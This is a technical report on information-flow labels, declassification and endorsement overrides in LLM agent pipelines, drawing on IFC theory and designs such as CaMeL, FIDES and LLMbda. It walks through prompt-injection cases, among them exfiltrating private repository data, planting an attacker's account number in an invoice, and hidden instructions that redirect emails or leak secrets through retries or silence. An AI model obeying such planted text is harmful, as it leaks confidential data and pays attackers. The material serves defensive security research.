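# Declassification and Endorsement with Logged Justifications in LLM Agent Pipelines

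## Data labels, and why agents need exceptions to them

Information-flow control (IFC) is a computer security method that attaches a label to each piece of data, tracks the labels as a program copies and combines the data, and checks them before the data reaches a tool or a reader. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it to agents built on large language models (LLMs). An agent that never broke IFC's rules could do little ordinary office work, so IFC allows two deliberate exceptions. Declassification lets data reach readers whom its label excludes. Endorsement treats data as more trusted than its sources warrant. This report calls both of them overrides.

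Some systems require a written reason for each override and log it, in the hope that people will make exceptions sparingly and answer for them later. This can fail if an attacker is able to steer the override, or if the people who approve overrides stop examining them.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An LLM agent is a language model placed in a loop with software that it can operate. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. At each turn, a surrounding program passes the model the whole conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as "send this text to this address". The program runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Because the model executes nothing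 itself, the program can refuse any call before running it, and information-flow control (IFC) checks calls at that point.

The user's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* gives an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent working for a developer with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private information and posts it as a public comment.

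An attack need not contain an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice from a firm called Acme that carries an attacker's bank account number. The agent may carry out exactly the steps the user wanted and still pay the wrong party. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands will not catch this, because a bank account number contains no commands. Similarly, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how passwords that an agent loads while debugging a program can end up in an outgoing email even though every tool call matches the user's intent. Labels can help here because they record where data came from, regardless of what it looks like.

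### Labels and the rule for combining them

A label has two parts. The integrity part records how far the data is trusted, which in the simplest scheme is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part records who may read the data, either as a level such as "public" or "secret" or as a list of readers.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) bases the theory on a single relation between labels. A "may flow to" B, written A → B, when the policy permits information labelled A to enter a place labelled B. Public data may flow to a secret file, but secret data may not flow to a public one. With reader lists, data may flow to a place that has the same readers or fewer. For integrity, trusted data may flow to an untrusted place, but not the reverse. The integrity rule goes back to K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE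 report for the US Air Force that treats protecting data from corruption as the dual of protecting it from disclosure.

When a program combines data from several sources, the result takes the most restrictive label of its sources. Denning's exact version is the least upper bound: the least restrictive label to which every source may flow. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label for agent data as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t the level of trust. Two such labels combine as

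(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Only people on both lists may read the result, and it is no more trusted than its less trusted source.

Microsoft works this through for an office worker, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who has no right to the figures yet, has written out of curiosity. The first email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and the second {Alex, Marco}. A reply that draws on both has the readers

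{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. Had Priya copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. Nobody attacks anybody in this story. The label stops an ordinary indiscretion. Note too that {Alex} is stricter than either source's label, which is why the least upper bound is the safer definition to keep in mind.

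### The context label and noninterference

Information can also travel without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b started at some other value, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and credits J. S. Fenton with a way to catch it. Fenton gave a label to the program counter, which marks the instruction that runs next. When the program enters a branch that depends on a, the counter takes on a's label, and so does everything the program writes inside the branch. The counter gets its old label back when the program leaves the branch.

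The agent's version of this is the context label, which combines the labels of everything that influenced the current step. In their simplest design, Costa and colleagues compute it by combining the labels of all messages in the conversation. According to Microsoft, an experimental feature of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, updates such a label after each tool result and attaches it to the next call. In the GitHub attack, the context label would be (untrusted, private) once the agent had seen both the public issue and the private code, and a policy can forbid posting to a public page in that state. But unlike a program branch, an agent's conversation has no natural point at which the label can return to its earlier value, because whatever the model has read stays in the text it reads next.

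The ideal behind this bookkeeping is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if, for every sequence of commands that users give a system, deleting G's commands leaves the output u sees unchanged. SRI, where both worked, describes it as a guarantee that nothing done in one domain can influence what another later sees. For secrecy, G is the people who handle confidential data and u is an outsider, while for integrity, G is outsiders and u is the bank that receives payment orders.

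Any useful release of a secret breaks noninterference by definition, since the recipient sees something that depends on the secret. Costa and colleagues judge noninterference too strict for agents even when no one has asked for an exception, because it would roughly mean that an agent that has read anything secret could not use any tool that might write somewhere public. They use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into public places but still lets an observer infer a little from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

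### Label creep

Under the combining rule, each new message can only tighten the context label or leave it unchanged. The resulting buildup of restrictions is called label creep. For example, if the agent reads one untrusted web page early in the morning, everything it does in that conversation for the rest of the day is marked as untrusted.

Biba described this problem long before language models existed. Under the "low-water mark" policy in his MITRE report, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read, and never rises. Biba called this behavior "disagreeable" because a program could accidentally lock itself out of files it needed and would have to be restarted to regain access. The alternative was to forbid programs from reading less trusted data, which put many files out of reach. An agent that has to read incoming mail could hardly do its job under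 that rule.

In the email case, once the agent has read both messages, even a one-line note telling Marco to expect an answer on Friday carries the label {Alex}, though it contains nothing about sales. That label also excludes Priya, so the agent cannot send her own figures back to her.

Girrens and Wang measured how much label checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with optional prompt-injection attacks. Their agent, SPA, writes a complete plan before it reads anything and then checks the labels along the plan. Without attacks, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with the label checks off and 29.0% with them on. The checks rejected about 53% of runs outright, typically because the plan fed untrusted tool output into an action that required trusted input. They improved security only slightly in this test, from four successful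 attacks in 949 to none, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks.

Those figures are for a small model (GPT-5.4-nano) and a design that neither revises a rejected plan nor asks a person. They are best read as a measure of what is lost when labels have no exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier label-based systems lost up to 30% of task completion on the same benchmark.

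Better engineering recovers part of this. FIDES, an agent built by Costa and colleagues, keeps untrusted tool results in named variables. The model can give the instruction "send the contents of variable 1 to this colleague" without reading the contents, so the context label stays trusted. A second approach tracks more precisely which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) defines label creep narrowly, as labels from inputs that did not flow into the result, and its method removed 50.0% of such labels on one test agent. Under a FIDES-style integrity policy, the method still blocked all 34 attack calls.

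Neither approach helps when the action actually depends on the untrusted data. If an agent must pay the account whose number is printed in an email, that number flows from the email to the payment, and even a perfectly precise tracker would report that flow. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that in their system, APPA, when a call fails because the context is not trusted enough or the recipient is not a permitted reader, further reading cannot unblock it. Something outside the ordinary flow has to do so, such as a ruling on that call or an approved transformation of the data.

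### Declassification, endorsement and the logged reason

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by university and industry researchers, describes the two overrides as controlled exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. These limits matter because the scope of an override largely determines how dangerous it is.

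Kolluri and colleagues give an example in which a wide scope is attractive. A harmless but untrusted email lists ten jobs, each of which uses a tool that requires a trusted context. The user can approve ten calls or endorse the email once. Endorsing it once is less tedious, but would also let through an eleventh job hidden in the email. Their agent, Prudentia, offers endorsement but not declassification because, in their view, whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation for a blanket permission.

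The simplest log entry records that somebody allowed an exception, but gives no claim that an auditor could test. In APPA, every call that goes out despite an unmet requirement has a matching ruling in the log, which establishes that an authority approved it. A justification adds the claim on which the approval was based, such as "the account number matches the signed contract". An auditor can check that claim against the contract.

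But the record doesn't block anything by itself. Biba also described an audit-only version of the low-water mark policy, which allows every write and only records the lowest integrity level of anything that could have gone into each file. That would help someone trace corruption afterwards. To prevent corruption, an approver has to read the reason before the action happens and be able to refuse.

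### The example of the invoice

The example used throughout is a company's finance office with an agent that can read mail, read the spending ledger, make payments and send email. An employee asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, which arrived by email, and then to send an outside contractor a summary of the company's spending on their joint project. The ledger is confidential to finance staff. The payment tool requires a trusted context and a trusted account number, and the email tool requires every recipient to have permission to read the text.

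| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | trusted; anyone | trusted; anyone | none needed |
| Read the invoice | untrusted; finance and supplier | untrusted; finance and supplier | reading allowed |
| Pay the account in the invoice | | unchanged | blocked: needs an endorsement |
| Read the ledger | trusted; finance | untrusted; finance | reading allowed |
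| Send the summary to the contractor | | unchanged | blocked: needs a declassification |

Both blocks are correct under the rules, and both stand in the way of work that the employee legitimately wants done.

The endorsement concerns a number whose label records only that it came from outside. The number may well be genuine, but to find out, the approver (a person, a fixed rule or another model) needs evidence from a source other than the email, such as the account details in the supplier's contract.

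For the declassification, the source is reliable and the question is how much to release. The contractor needs a project total and perhaps a breakdown by month, but not the rates the company pays to the contractor's competitors. The order of the steps also matters, because the agent writes the summary with the supplier's email still in its context. A sentence hidden in the invoice could make the agent add to the summary or send it to a different address. If the agent had dealt with the contractor first, the supplier could not have influenced the release. Robust declassification addresses this danger by requiring that an attacker who can alter untrusted data learn no more than one who only observes. Transparent endorsement, its counterpart for the payment, requires that whoever supplied the endorsed value was allowed to read everything it contains.

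## When an attacker can exploit an override

The supplier in the invoice example cannot approve a payment or release the ledger, but it can write text that the agent reads shortly before someone else takes either action. That may be enough to exploit the override. Programming-language researchers have studied this kind of influence since 2001 and have worked out conditions under which an attacker gains nothing from it. Their work was on ordinary programs, so the results apply only partly to LLM agents.

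### Robust declassification

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced the first of these conditions in *Robust Declassification* (2001). They compared a passive attacker, who only watches the public parts of a running system, with an active attacker, who also changes the parts that outsiders can write to. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic applied the idea to a small programming language in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006). They also pointed out that a robust system can be checked by considering only whether it releases the right things when the attacker does nothing, rather than thinking through every possible attack.

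Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails the condition:

p := u × s

Here s is secret, and the attacker can read p and set u. If u starts at 0, p is 0 whatever s is, so a passive attacker learns nothing. But an attacker who sets u to 1 can read s directly from p.

The definition in Myers and colleagues' paper makes this exact. Take two starting states M₁ and M₂ that differ only in their secrets, and two attacks a and a′. If the attacker cannot tell the states apart using a, the attacker must not be able to tell them apart using a′ either:

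(M₁, a) ≈ (M₂, a) ⟹ (M₁, a′) ≈ (M₂, a′)

where ≈ means that the attacker sees the same thing in both runs. In the example, let s be 2 in M₁ and 3 in M₂. With u = 0 the attacker sees 0 both times. With u = 1 the attacker sees 2 in one run and 3 in the other, so the implication fails. The definition needs four runs because one has to vary the secret to find out whether anything leaks, and vary the attack to find out whether the attacker controls the leak.

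Suppose a program declassifies z if a condition x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what the program releases. Myers and colleagues therefore require that an attacker be unable to influence either the decision to release data or the data released. They enforce this with a type system, a set of rules that a tool checks against the program text before the program runs. The rule for declassification requires high integrity for both the data and the program-counter label, which corresponds to an agent's context label.

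An earlier type system by Zdancewic checked only whether an attacker could influence the decision to declassify. Myers and colleagues give a counterexample that this check misses, in which an untrusted value determines which of two secrets the program copies into y, and the program then declassifies y unconditionally. The attacker cannot affect whether the release happens, but chooses which secret it contains.

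In the invoice example, the supplier's email is in the agent's context throughout, so it can influence both the decision to release the spending summary and the summary's text. Having the employee order the release personally would protect the decision but not the text.

### Qualified robustness

Some reasonable programs are not robust. Myers and colleagues describe a seller of information whose customers choose which of two secret items to buy. The choice comes from an untrusted source and changes what the program releases, but the seller doesn't mind which one they choose, as long as they pay. Battleship has the same structure. An opponent picks a square, and the program must reveal whether it contains a ship. The opponent should control which square the program reveals, but should not be able to extract the rest of the board.

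Adding an endorsement operation and weakening the condition to qualified robustness permits this. The definition treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, then requires robustness for the rest of the program. Endorsing a value therefore means that it may come from an attacker and that the security policy does not depend on what it is.

A Battleship program can accept whichever move a player chooses, but a company cares which account it pays, so endorsing the account number on an invoice needs support from a check. Myers and colleagues describe a similar case, a routine for changing passwords that endorses both the old and the new password typed by an untrusted user. They justify this by assuming that comparing the old password with the stored one gives enough assurance. Comparing the invoice's account number with the account details in the supplier's contract could do the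 same for the payment.

The attacker also must not be able to influence the decision to endorse. If an attacker can choose whether the program endorses a value, and that value later triggers a release, the attacker indirectly controls the release. The type system rejects such programs.

The definition of qualified robustness has a gap, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge. A program could reduce an untrusted number to 0 or 1, endorse it, and then release a secret if the number is greater than 42, which can never happen. The next line could release the same secret whenever the attacker sets a flag. This second release is an obvious leak, but the definition misses it because it treats the endorsed number as if it could be 43, and so counts the secret as already released. The type system still rejects this program, so the label rules are safer here than the definition that motivates them.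 Five years later, *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) still called it a continuing challenge to define what security remains once a language has both kinds of override.

### Transparent endorsement

Robustness restricts the data that a program may declassify. Until 2017 these type systems put no matching restriction on the confidentiality of data that a program may endorse. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, show the consequences with a password checker that obeys all the earlier rules:

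1. The checker receives a guess from an untrusted user. The programmer has labelled the guess secret, which sounds prudent.
2. The checker endorses the guess, because otherwise untrusted data would influence the release in step 4.
3. It compares the guess with the stored password.
4. It declassifies the answer, yes or no, and returns it to the user.

The labels permit faulty or malicious code to pass in the stored password as the guess, because the password is secret and trusted, the guess is secret and untrusted, and trusted data may always flow to an untrusted place. The comparison then succeeds, and an attacker can log in even though neither they nor the code's author has seen the password.

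The fix is to label the guess as readable by the person who makes it. The password then cannot flow into the guess, so anyone who guesses correctly must know the password. The less secret label makes the program safer, which most people would not expect.

Their sealed-bid auction has the same flaw. Alice and Bob both trust an auctioneer to collect the bids and open them together.

1. Alice sends a bid of, say, 100. Under its label, only Alice vouches for it, and nobody may view it until both Alice and Bob agree to its release.
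2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice cannot change it afterwards, and broadcasts it in sealed form.
3. Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can compute with it. Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one", which is 101. This bid has the same secrecy as Alice's, and only Bob vouches for it.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

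The declassification in step 5 is robust under the earlier rules, since both bids are trusted by then. The mistake is in step 4, where the auctioneer endorses a number as Bob's although it contains information that Bob was not allowed to read. If the labels instead let only Alice release her bid and only Bob release his, then "Alice's bid plus one" is not allowed to flow into Bob's bid.

Kanniwadi and Myers call Bob's trick mauling, which means changing data as a function of other data that one may be unable to see. The term comes from cryptography, where some schemes let an attacker turn an encrypted message into a related one. Ordinary computers allow it too. For example, a UNIX process with permission to write a file but not to read it can still blank out a page or append text.

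LLM agents make mauling easy because they follow instructions written in plain language. A supplier who has never seen the ledger could write on an invoice that the amount due is "whatever remains in the project budget". An agent that followed this instruction would look up the figure and fill it in. If the finance office then endorses the amount as the supplier's, the supplier, like Bob, has used a secret value without being able to read it.

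### The label conditions and nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues call an endorsement transparent if the people who supplied the data could read everything in it. Declassification thus needs a minimum of integrity, and endorsement has a maximum of confidentiality. Their type system states both as conditions on labels. Write C(ℓ) and I(ℓ) for the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label ℓ, pc for the context label, ⊔ for the combining of labels, and → for "may flow to". A program may declassify data from label ℓ′ to label ℓ if the integrity part stays the same, if pc → ℓ, and if

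C(ℓ′) → C(ℓ) ⊔ Δ(I(ℓ′ ⊔ pc)).

The operator Δ turns an integrity level into the matching confidentiality level, so that "Bob could have influenced this" becomes "Bob may read this". In words, anyone who could have influenced the data or the decision must already have the right to read whatever the declassification newly exposes. For endorsement, the confidentiality part stays the same, again pc → ℓ, and

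I(ℓ′) → I(ℓ) ⊔ ∇(C(ℓ′ ⊔ pc)),

where ∇ converts in the opposite direction, from confidentiality to integrity.

In the flawed auction, Bob's bid has integrity B and confidentiality A∧B, and the auctioneer wants to raise its integrity to A∧B. The right-hand side of the endorsement condition is A∧B. Data that only Bob vouches for may not flow to a place where both must vouch, so the check fails. In the repaired auction, the bid has confidentiality B. The right-hand side then combines A∧B with B, which gives the less trusted label, B. Since B → B, the check succeeds.

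Robust declassification and transparent endorsement are hard to guarantee in the same program, because overrides are supposed to affect one another. In the password checker, the endorsed guess ought to influence the declassified answer. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore define a combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, which compares runs only up to the next override. If two attacks have led to the same trusted values so far, the next declassification may not reveal more under one attack than under the other. A mirror-image requirement covers endorsements. They prove that every program that passes their type system satisfies the combined condition.

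They also prove that data which is both secret from the attacker and open to the attacker's influence can be neither declassified nor endorsed. Under the older rules, a program could endorse such data first and then declassify it. The spending summary in the invoice example is too untrusted to declassify and, because the supplier may not read the ledger, too secret to endorse. The agent has to write a new summary in a conversation that never contained the email.

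The requirement pc → ℓ is even more awkward for agents. Once a model has read the ledger, its context label excludes the contractor, so the model is no longer allowed to decide to send the contractor anything. Likewise, a model that has read the invoice is not allowed to decide to endorse the number on it. The decision has to come from a source that the data has not influenced, such as the employee's original request or a plan the agent fixed before reading the data. FIDES's unopened variables are one way to keep the data out of the model's context.

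### What, who, where and when

The conditions so far mostly concern who can influence an override. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, surveyed proposed definitions of safe release and sorted them by whether they concern what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. They placed robust declassification under "who".

A declassification policy can be dangerous if it leaves a question open, such as who chooses the information to be released. For example, a policy may let a shop reveal at most four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, without specifying who picks the digits. An attacker can then ask for different digits each time and assemble the whole number after a few purchases.

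Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the same four questions apply to endorsement. The answers for the two overrides in the finance office might be as follows.

| Question | Releasing the summary | Endorsing the account number |
|---|---|---|
| What | the project total and a monthly breakdown | the account number, but nothing else in the invoice |
| Who | finance staff choose the content and the recipient | finance staff decide; the supplier only provides the number |
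| Where | one email to the contractor's address on file | the account field of this one payment |
| When | once, after the employee's request | after a match with the supplier's contract |

Suppose the office settled only the first row and allowed "project totals, but no individual rates". A contractor who could choose which costs each total included might ask for the project's full cost and then for the cost without one competitor. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the competitor's bill. Both releases follow the rule about what may be released, but they leak the bill because the contractor can control the selection and ask twice.

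Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for testing a definition of safe release. One is that an intended release must not hide an unintended one. Qualified robustness fails this test, as the program with the impossible number 43 showed. Another is that adding a declassification to a secure program should never make it count as insecure. Each declassification widens what the policy permits, so a program that declassified everything would have very little left to violate. A clean result from a label checker therefore means little unless someone has also looked at how many overrides the program contains and what they release.

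### Why a complete list of overrides is worth auditing

Programmers who use information-flow control have long assumed that they can focus their review on the overrides and largely trust the label rules to cover the rest of the program. A study of app-store review offered some evidence that this holds in practice. Kanniwadi and Myers, who call the assumption a folk theorem, found no formal statement of it and supply one.

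They borrow a method from cryptography called the real-ideal paradigm. One describes a strong, realistic attacker and a much weaker, imaginary one. A system is secure if, for everything the strong attacker can do, some weak attacker can achieve exactly the same result:

for every A_real there is an A_ideal such that ⟦p | A_real⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A_ideal⟧,

where ⟦p | A⟧ stands for everything observable when program p runs alongside attacker A. This includes both the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker manages to learn and pass on.

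The strong attacker in this model can read all public data and change all untrusted data at every step of the program, and can modify data without seeing it. The security conditions differ in how they limit the weak attacker.

| Condition | What the weak attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | neither read nor change anything |
| Robust declassification | read public data |
| Transparent endorsement | insert values of the attacker's own choosing, without reading anything |
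| Nonmalleable information flow | read public data and insert values of the attacker's own choosing |

This is much simpler than comparing four runs, and sometimes more accurate. Suppose someone changes the flawed auction so that it always returns 0. Nobody can then gain by mauling a bid, so the new definition accepts the program. The 2017 definition rejects the program because that definition refers to the endorsements even if they don't affect the outcome.

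Kanniwadi and Myers's main theorem uses an even weaker attacker, who can act only at the overrides. This attacker may choose the value when the program endorses something and read the result when it declassifies something. They prove that if a program passes their type system, anything the strong attacker can achieve, this weaker attacker can achieve too. They checked the proof with the Rocq proof assistant.

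The proof constructs the weak attacker from the strong one. The weak attacker starts with a copy of the program and its initial public data, and simulates the strong attacker's moves on it. The copy stays accurate between declassifications because the label rules prevent secrets from affecting public data. Only a declassification can add something to the public data that the attacker could not have computed, and the weak attacker may look at the program's public data when that happens.

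This gives an auditor a finite number of places to check, which in the finance office are the two overrides. For the endorsement, the auditor considers every account number the supplier might have sent and what the company would do with it. For the declassification, the auditor considers what the contractor could learn from the text. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the auditor can ignore how the agent parsed the invoice, the order in which it searched the ledger and the intermediate notes it wrote, because an attacker can gain nothing from those steps that they couldn't also gain through the two overrides.

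The list of overrides must be complete. If the agent also has a command-line tool that can copy the ledger into a public folder with no label check, the company has a third, unlisted override. Even a careful audit of the two listed overrides would not find it. The auditor also has to consider values that an attacker could have sent, not just those that arrived, because a log full of correct account numbers is weak evidence about what would happen with a false one.

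### Assumptions that an LLM agent may break

The theorem applies to a program that a type checker has fully checked. A conventional agent has no such program, because the model decides at each turn which tool to call next. Designers can write the fixed parts of an agent in a checked language and treat the model as a component whose output may depend on everything it has read. The LLMbda calculus, a formal language for agent programs, takes this kind of approach. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how much of the agent's behavior the checked part controls.

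Kanniwadi and Myers also assume that an attacker can read whatever the attacker can write. This assumption fits email, where senders know what they wrote, better than it fits a web form that files complaints in an internal tracker. Outsiders can use the form to add to records they cannot read, and an agent that works on the tracker will mix their text with confidential notes.

Their model also fixes trust at the start of the run. In agent pipelines, trust often changes during the run, for example when a user connects a new tool or clicks "always allow", or when an attacker takes over a colleague's account. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, built a language in which programs can change who trusts whom while they run, and proved that it still provides robust declassification. They were worried about administrators who update permissions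 based on partly trusted information, since a malicious user may mislead an administrator into carrying out an attack for them. Someone who approves an agent's request can be misled in much the same way.

The theorem does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes. A hidden instruction in the invoice might tell the agent to stop without replying if a competitor's rate is above some figure. The contractor would learn something about that rate from the missing email, although no text went out and the log contains no declassification. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023), which restates robust declassification and transparent endorsement in a logic of knowledge, reports a potential problem with how the older theory's standard definition of robustness handles termination.

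Another difficulty is that the theorem covers only deterministic programs. Kanniwadi and Myers leave probabilistic ones to future work. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same email from an attacker may have no effect in one run and succeed in the next. A definition suited to agents would have to compare the probabilities of outcomes.

Logged justifications can also let an attacker influence an override. The theory treats an override as a fixed statement that the program reaches without the attacker's influence. If an approver decides case by case, the attacker must not be able to influence that decision either. Yet in many designs the approver learns about the case from the model. If the model has read the supplier's email before it writes the justification, the justification is untrusted data, like everything else the model writes from then on. The model might have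 copied "the account number matches the signed contract" from the email. The approver can keep the supplier from influencing the decision by opening the contract instead of relying on that sentence.

### Secure overrides that are still mistakes

An override can satisfy all these conditions and still be a bad idea. A program that publishes the company's entire ledger every Friday is robust, because no outsider affects what it publishes or when. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that under robust declassification, any leak counts as intended unless an active attacker can affect it. Myers and colleagues say that robustness alone is not meant to settle whether a release is secure.

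Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions. They agreed that the reason for a release matters, but left it out of the code-level theory because it belongs to the design stage, before anyone writes the code. With an agent, the need for an override often arises during a task that nobody designed in advance, so someone has to supply the reason then.

Suppose a thief sends the finance office a convincing invoice with the thief's own account number on it. The thief can read everything in the invoice, so endorsing it is transparent. The employee ordered the payment before the agent opened the email, so the thief did not influence the decision to endorse. The endorsement meets every condition in the theory, and the company pays the thief. An auditor with a complete list of overrides would know to look at this one, but would still need the real supplier's contract to see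 that it was wrong.

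## Overrides written into an agent's program

In the thief's case, the instruction to pay came before the agent read the invoice. Several agent designs enforce this sequence. One model plans the task, including any overrides, without ever reading untrusted text, while a second model with no tools reads that text. The designs differ in what the second model may pass back to the first and in what checks it.

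### Separating the planner from the reader

The split between a privileged and a quarantined model goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), by the software developer Simon Willison. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no access to tools. An ordinary program, the controller, handles the exchange between them by storing content in variables and giving the privileged model only the variables' names. If the user wants a summary of an email, the controller stores the email as variable 1 and the privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as variable 2 and displays it.

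Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass the answer to the privileged model. In information-flow control terms, this is an endorsement.

Splitting the agent into a privileged and a quarantined model protects the choice of tools better than the values passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an attack that researchers at Google DeepMind found. A user asks the agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without ever reading the hidden instruction.

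DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the plan might be:

```
mail    = read_latest_email("supplier")
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", mail)
pay(account)
```

CaMeL's interpreter records which variables each variable was derived from. The record shows that `account` came from `mail`, so the interpreter can stop the payment if the payment tool requires a trusted account. If an email is addressed to an unknown recipient, the system can ask the user whether to send it. An untrusted value therefore reaches a protected tool only if the tool's policy allows it or a person approves it.

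FIDES can also let small answers through automatically. It adds a data type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that should create a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the emails and reads only the answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable that the planner never reads. A policy may accept the yes-or-no answer as a basis for action because whoever wrote the emails controls only one bit. The published tests of FIDES did not include these restricted answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so the tests do not show how well this form of endorsement works.

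All three designs assume that the planner's other inputs can be trusted. Girrens and Wang point out that a planner usually reads its tools' names and descriptions, and that a malicious description can mislead it before any tool returns a result.

### The endorse rule in LLMbda

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one, a program sets a flag to true, then changes it to false unless a bank balance is high. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when it runs the assignment, so when it skips the assignment, the flag still counts as public, and the recipient of an email that depends on the flag learns that the balance is high. In another, CaMeL retries failed plans from a loop that its tracking does not cover. Each retry can reveal one bit, whether the policy blocked the last attempt, so an attacker who can cause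 enough retries can collect a whole secret.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. Proofs in the proof assistant Lean establish its security properties and cover the interpreter that runs the agents. A program can `fork` a conversation to continue it on a temporary copy, or `clear` it to empty it. The language does not impose a split between two models, but a program can create a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, showing the model an email and keeping only the answer.

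In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret, and combining two labels means taking their union. An override has the form `endorse t v`, where t is the label the programmer wants and v is the value. If v has the label ℓ, the result has the label

pc ⊔ (I(t), C(ℓ)),

where pc is the context label and I and C again pick out the integrity and confidentiality parts. The programmer's target sets the integrity, the value keeps its own confidentiality, and the rule then adds the context label. With the empty set as the target, this gives:

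| Context label | Label of the value | Label after `endorse` |
|---|---|---|
| {} | {U} | {} |
| {} | {U, S} | {S} |
| {U} | {U} | {U} |

In LLMbda, `endorse` has no effect in an untrusted context. This matters for agents because models write code at run time. If a model has read the supplier's email, its conversation has the label {U}, and LLMbda runs any code from that conversation in the context {U}. The supplier could get the model to write `endorse` around the account number, but the number would still be untrusted. The older type system of Myers and colleagues rejects programs in which an attacker influences the decision to endorse, while LLMbda runs them without the endorsement taking effect.

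### What the theorem protects

The theorem about `endorse` concerns secrets. It covers two runs of the same program from starting states that differ only in their secret data. Because a language model's answers are partly random, each run has a range of possible public results with different probabilities. Garby and colleagues prove that the two sets of probabilities are always compatible, meaning that a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either run does.

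If the program always finishes, compatible distributions must be identical, so the public results reveal nothing about the secrets. If it fails to finish 10% of the time from either start, the probability of a given result can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and however much the program endorses. It also covers randomized programs, which Kanniwadi and Myers's theorem does not.

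There is no matching guarantee for integrity, and could hardly be one, because `endorse` exists to let untrusted data influence trusted results. If a plan endorses the account number in an email, the sender chooses the account. The language also lets a careless planner endorse everything it reads.

As the table shows, the rule also lets a value that is both untrusted and secret become trusted while staying secret, which transparent endorsement forbids. The supplier who writes that the amount due is "whatever remains in the project budget" could get that figure endorsed. The figure would still carry the ledger's confidentiality label, and the payment tool in Garby and colleagues' banking tests rejects an amount that the recipient may not read. That protection lasts only until something declassifies the figure. LLMbda has no declassification operation, but Garby and colleagues note that swapping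 the two parts of the label would produce one, with a theorem that protects integrity instead. Neither version of the theorem is enough for the finance office, which needs both overrides in one task.

### Endorsing a value only once

The context label stops an attacker's `endorse` only while the attacker's text counts as untrusted. For example, a plan might extract a paragraph from the supplier's email, endorse it for convenience and use it in a prompt that asks a model for more code. The conversation then counts as trusted, so the new code runs in a trusted context, and the supplier can obtain further endorsements by influencing what the model writes.

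Garby and colleagues block such chains with a third mark, E, for data that has already passed through an endorsement. Generated code may no longer use `endorse` itself and has to call a wrapper. In simplified notation:

```
robust_endorse(v):
    assert v does not carry E     # otherwise the program stops
    return endorse(v) with E added
```

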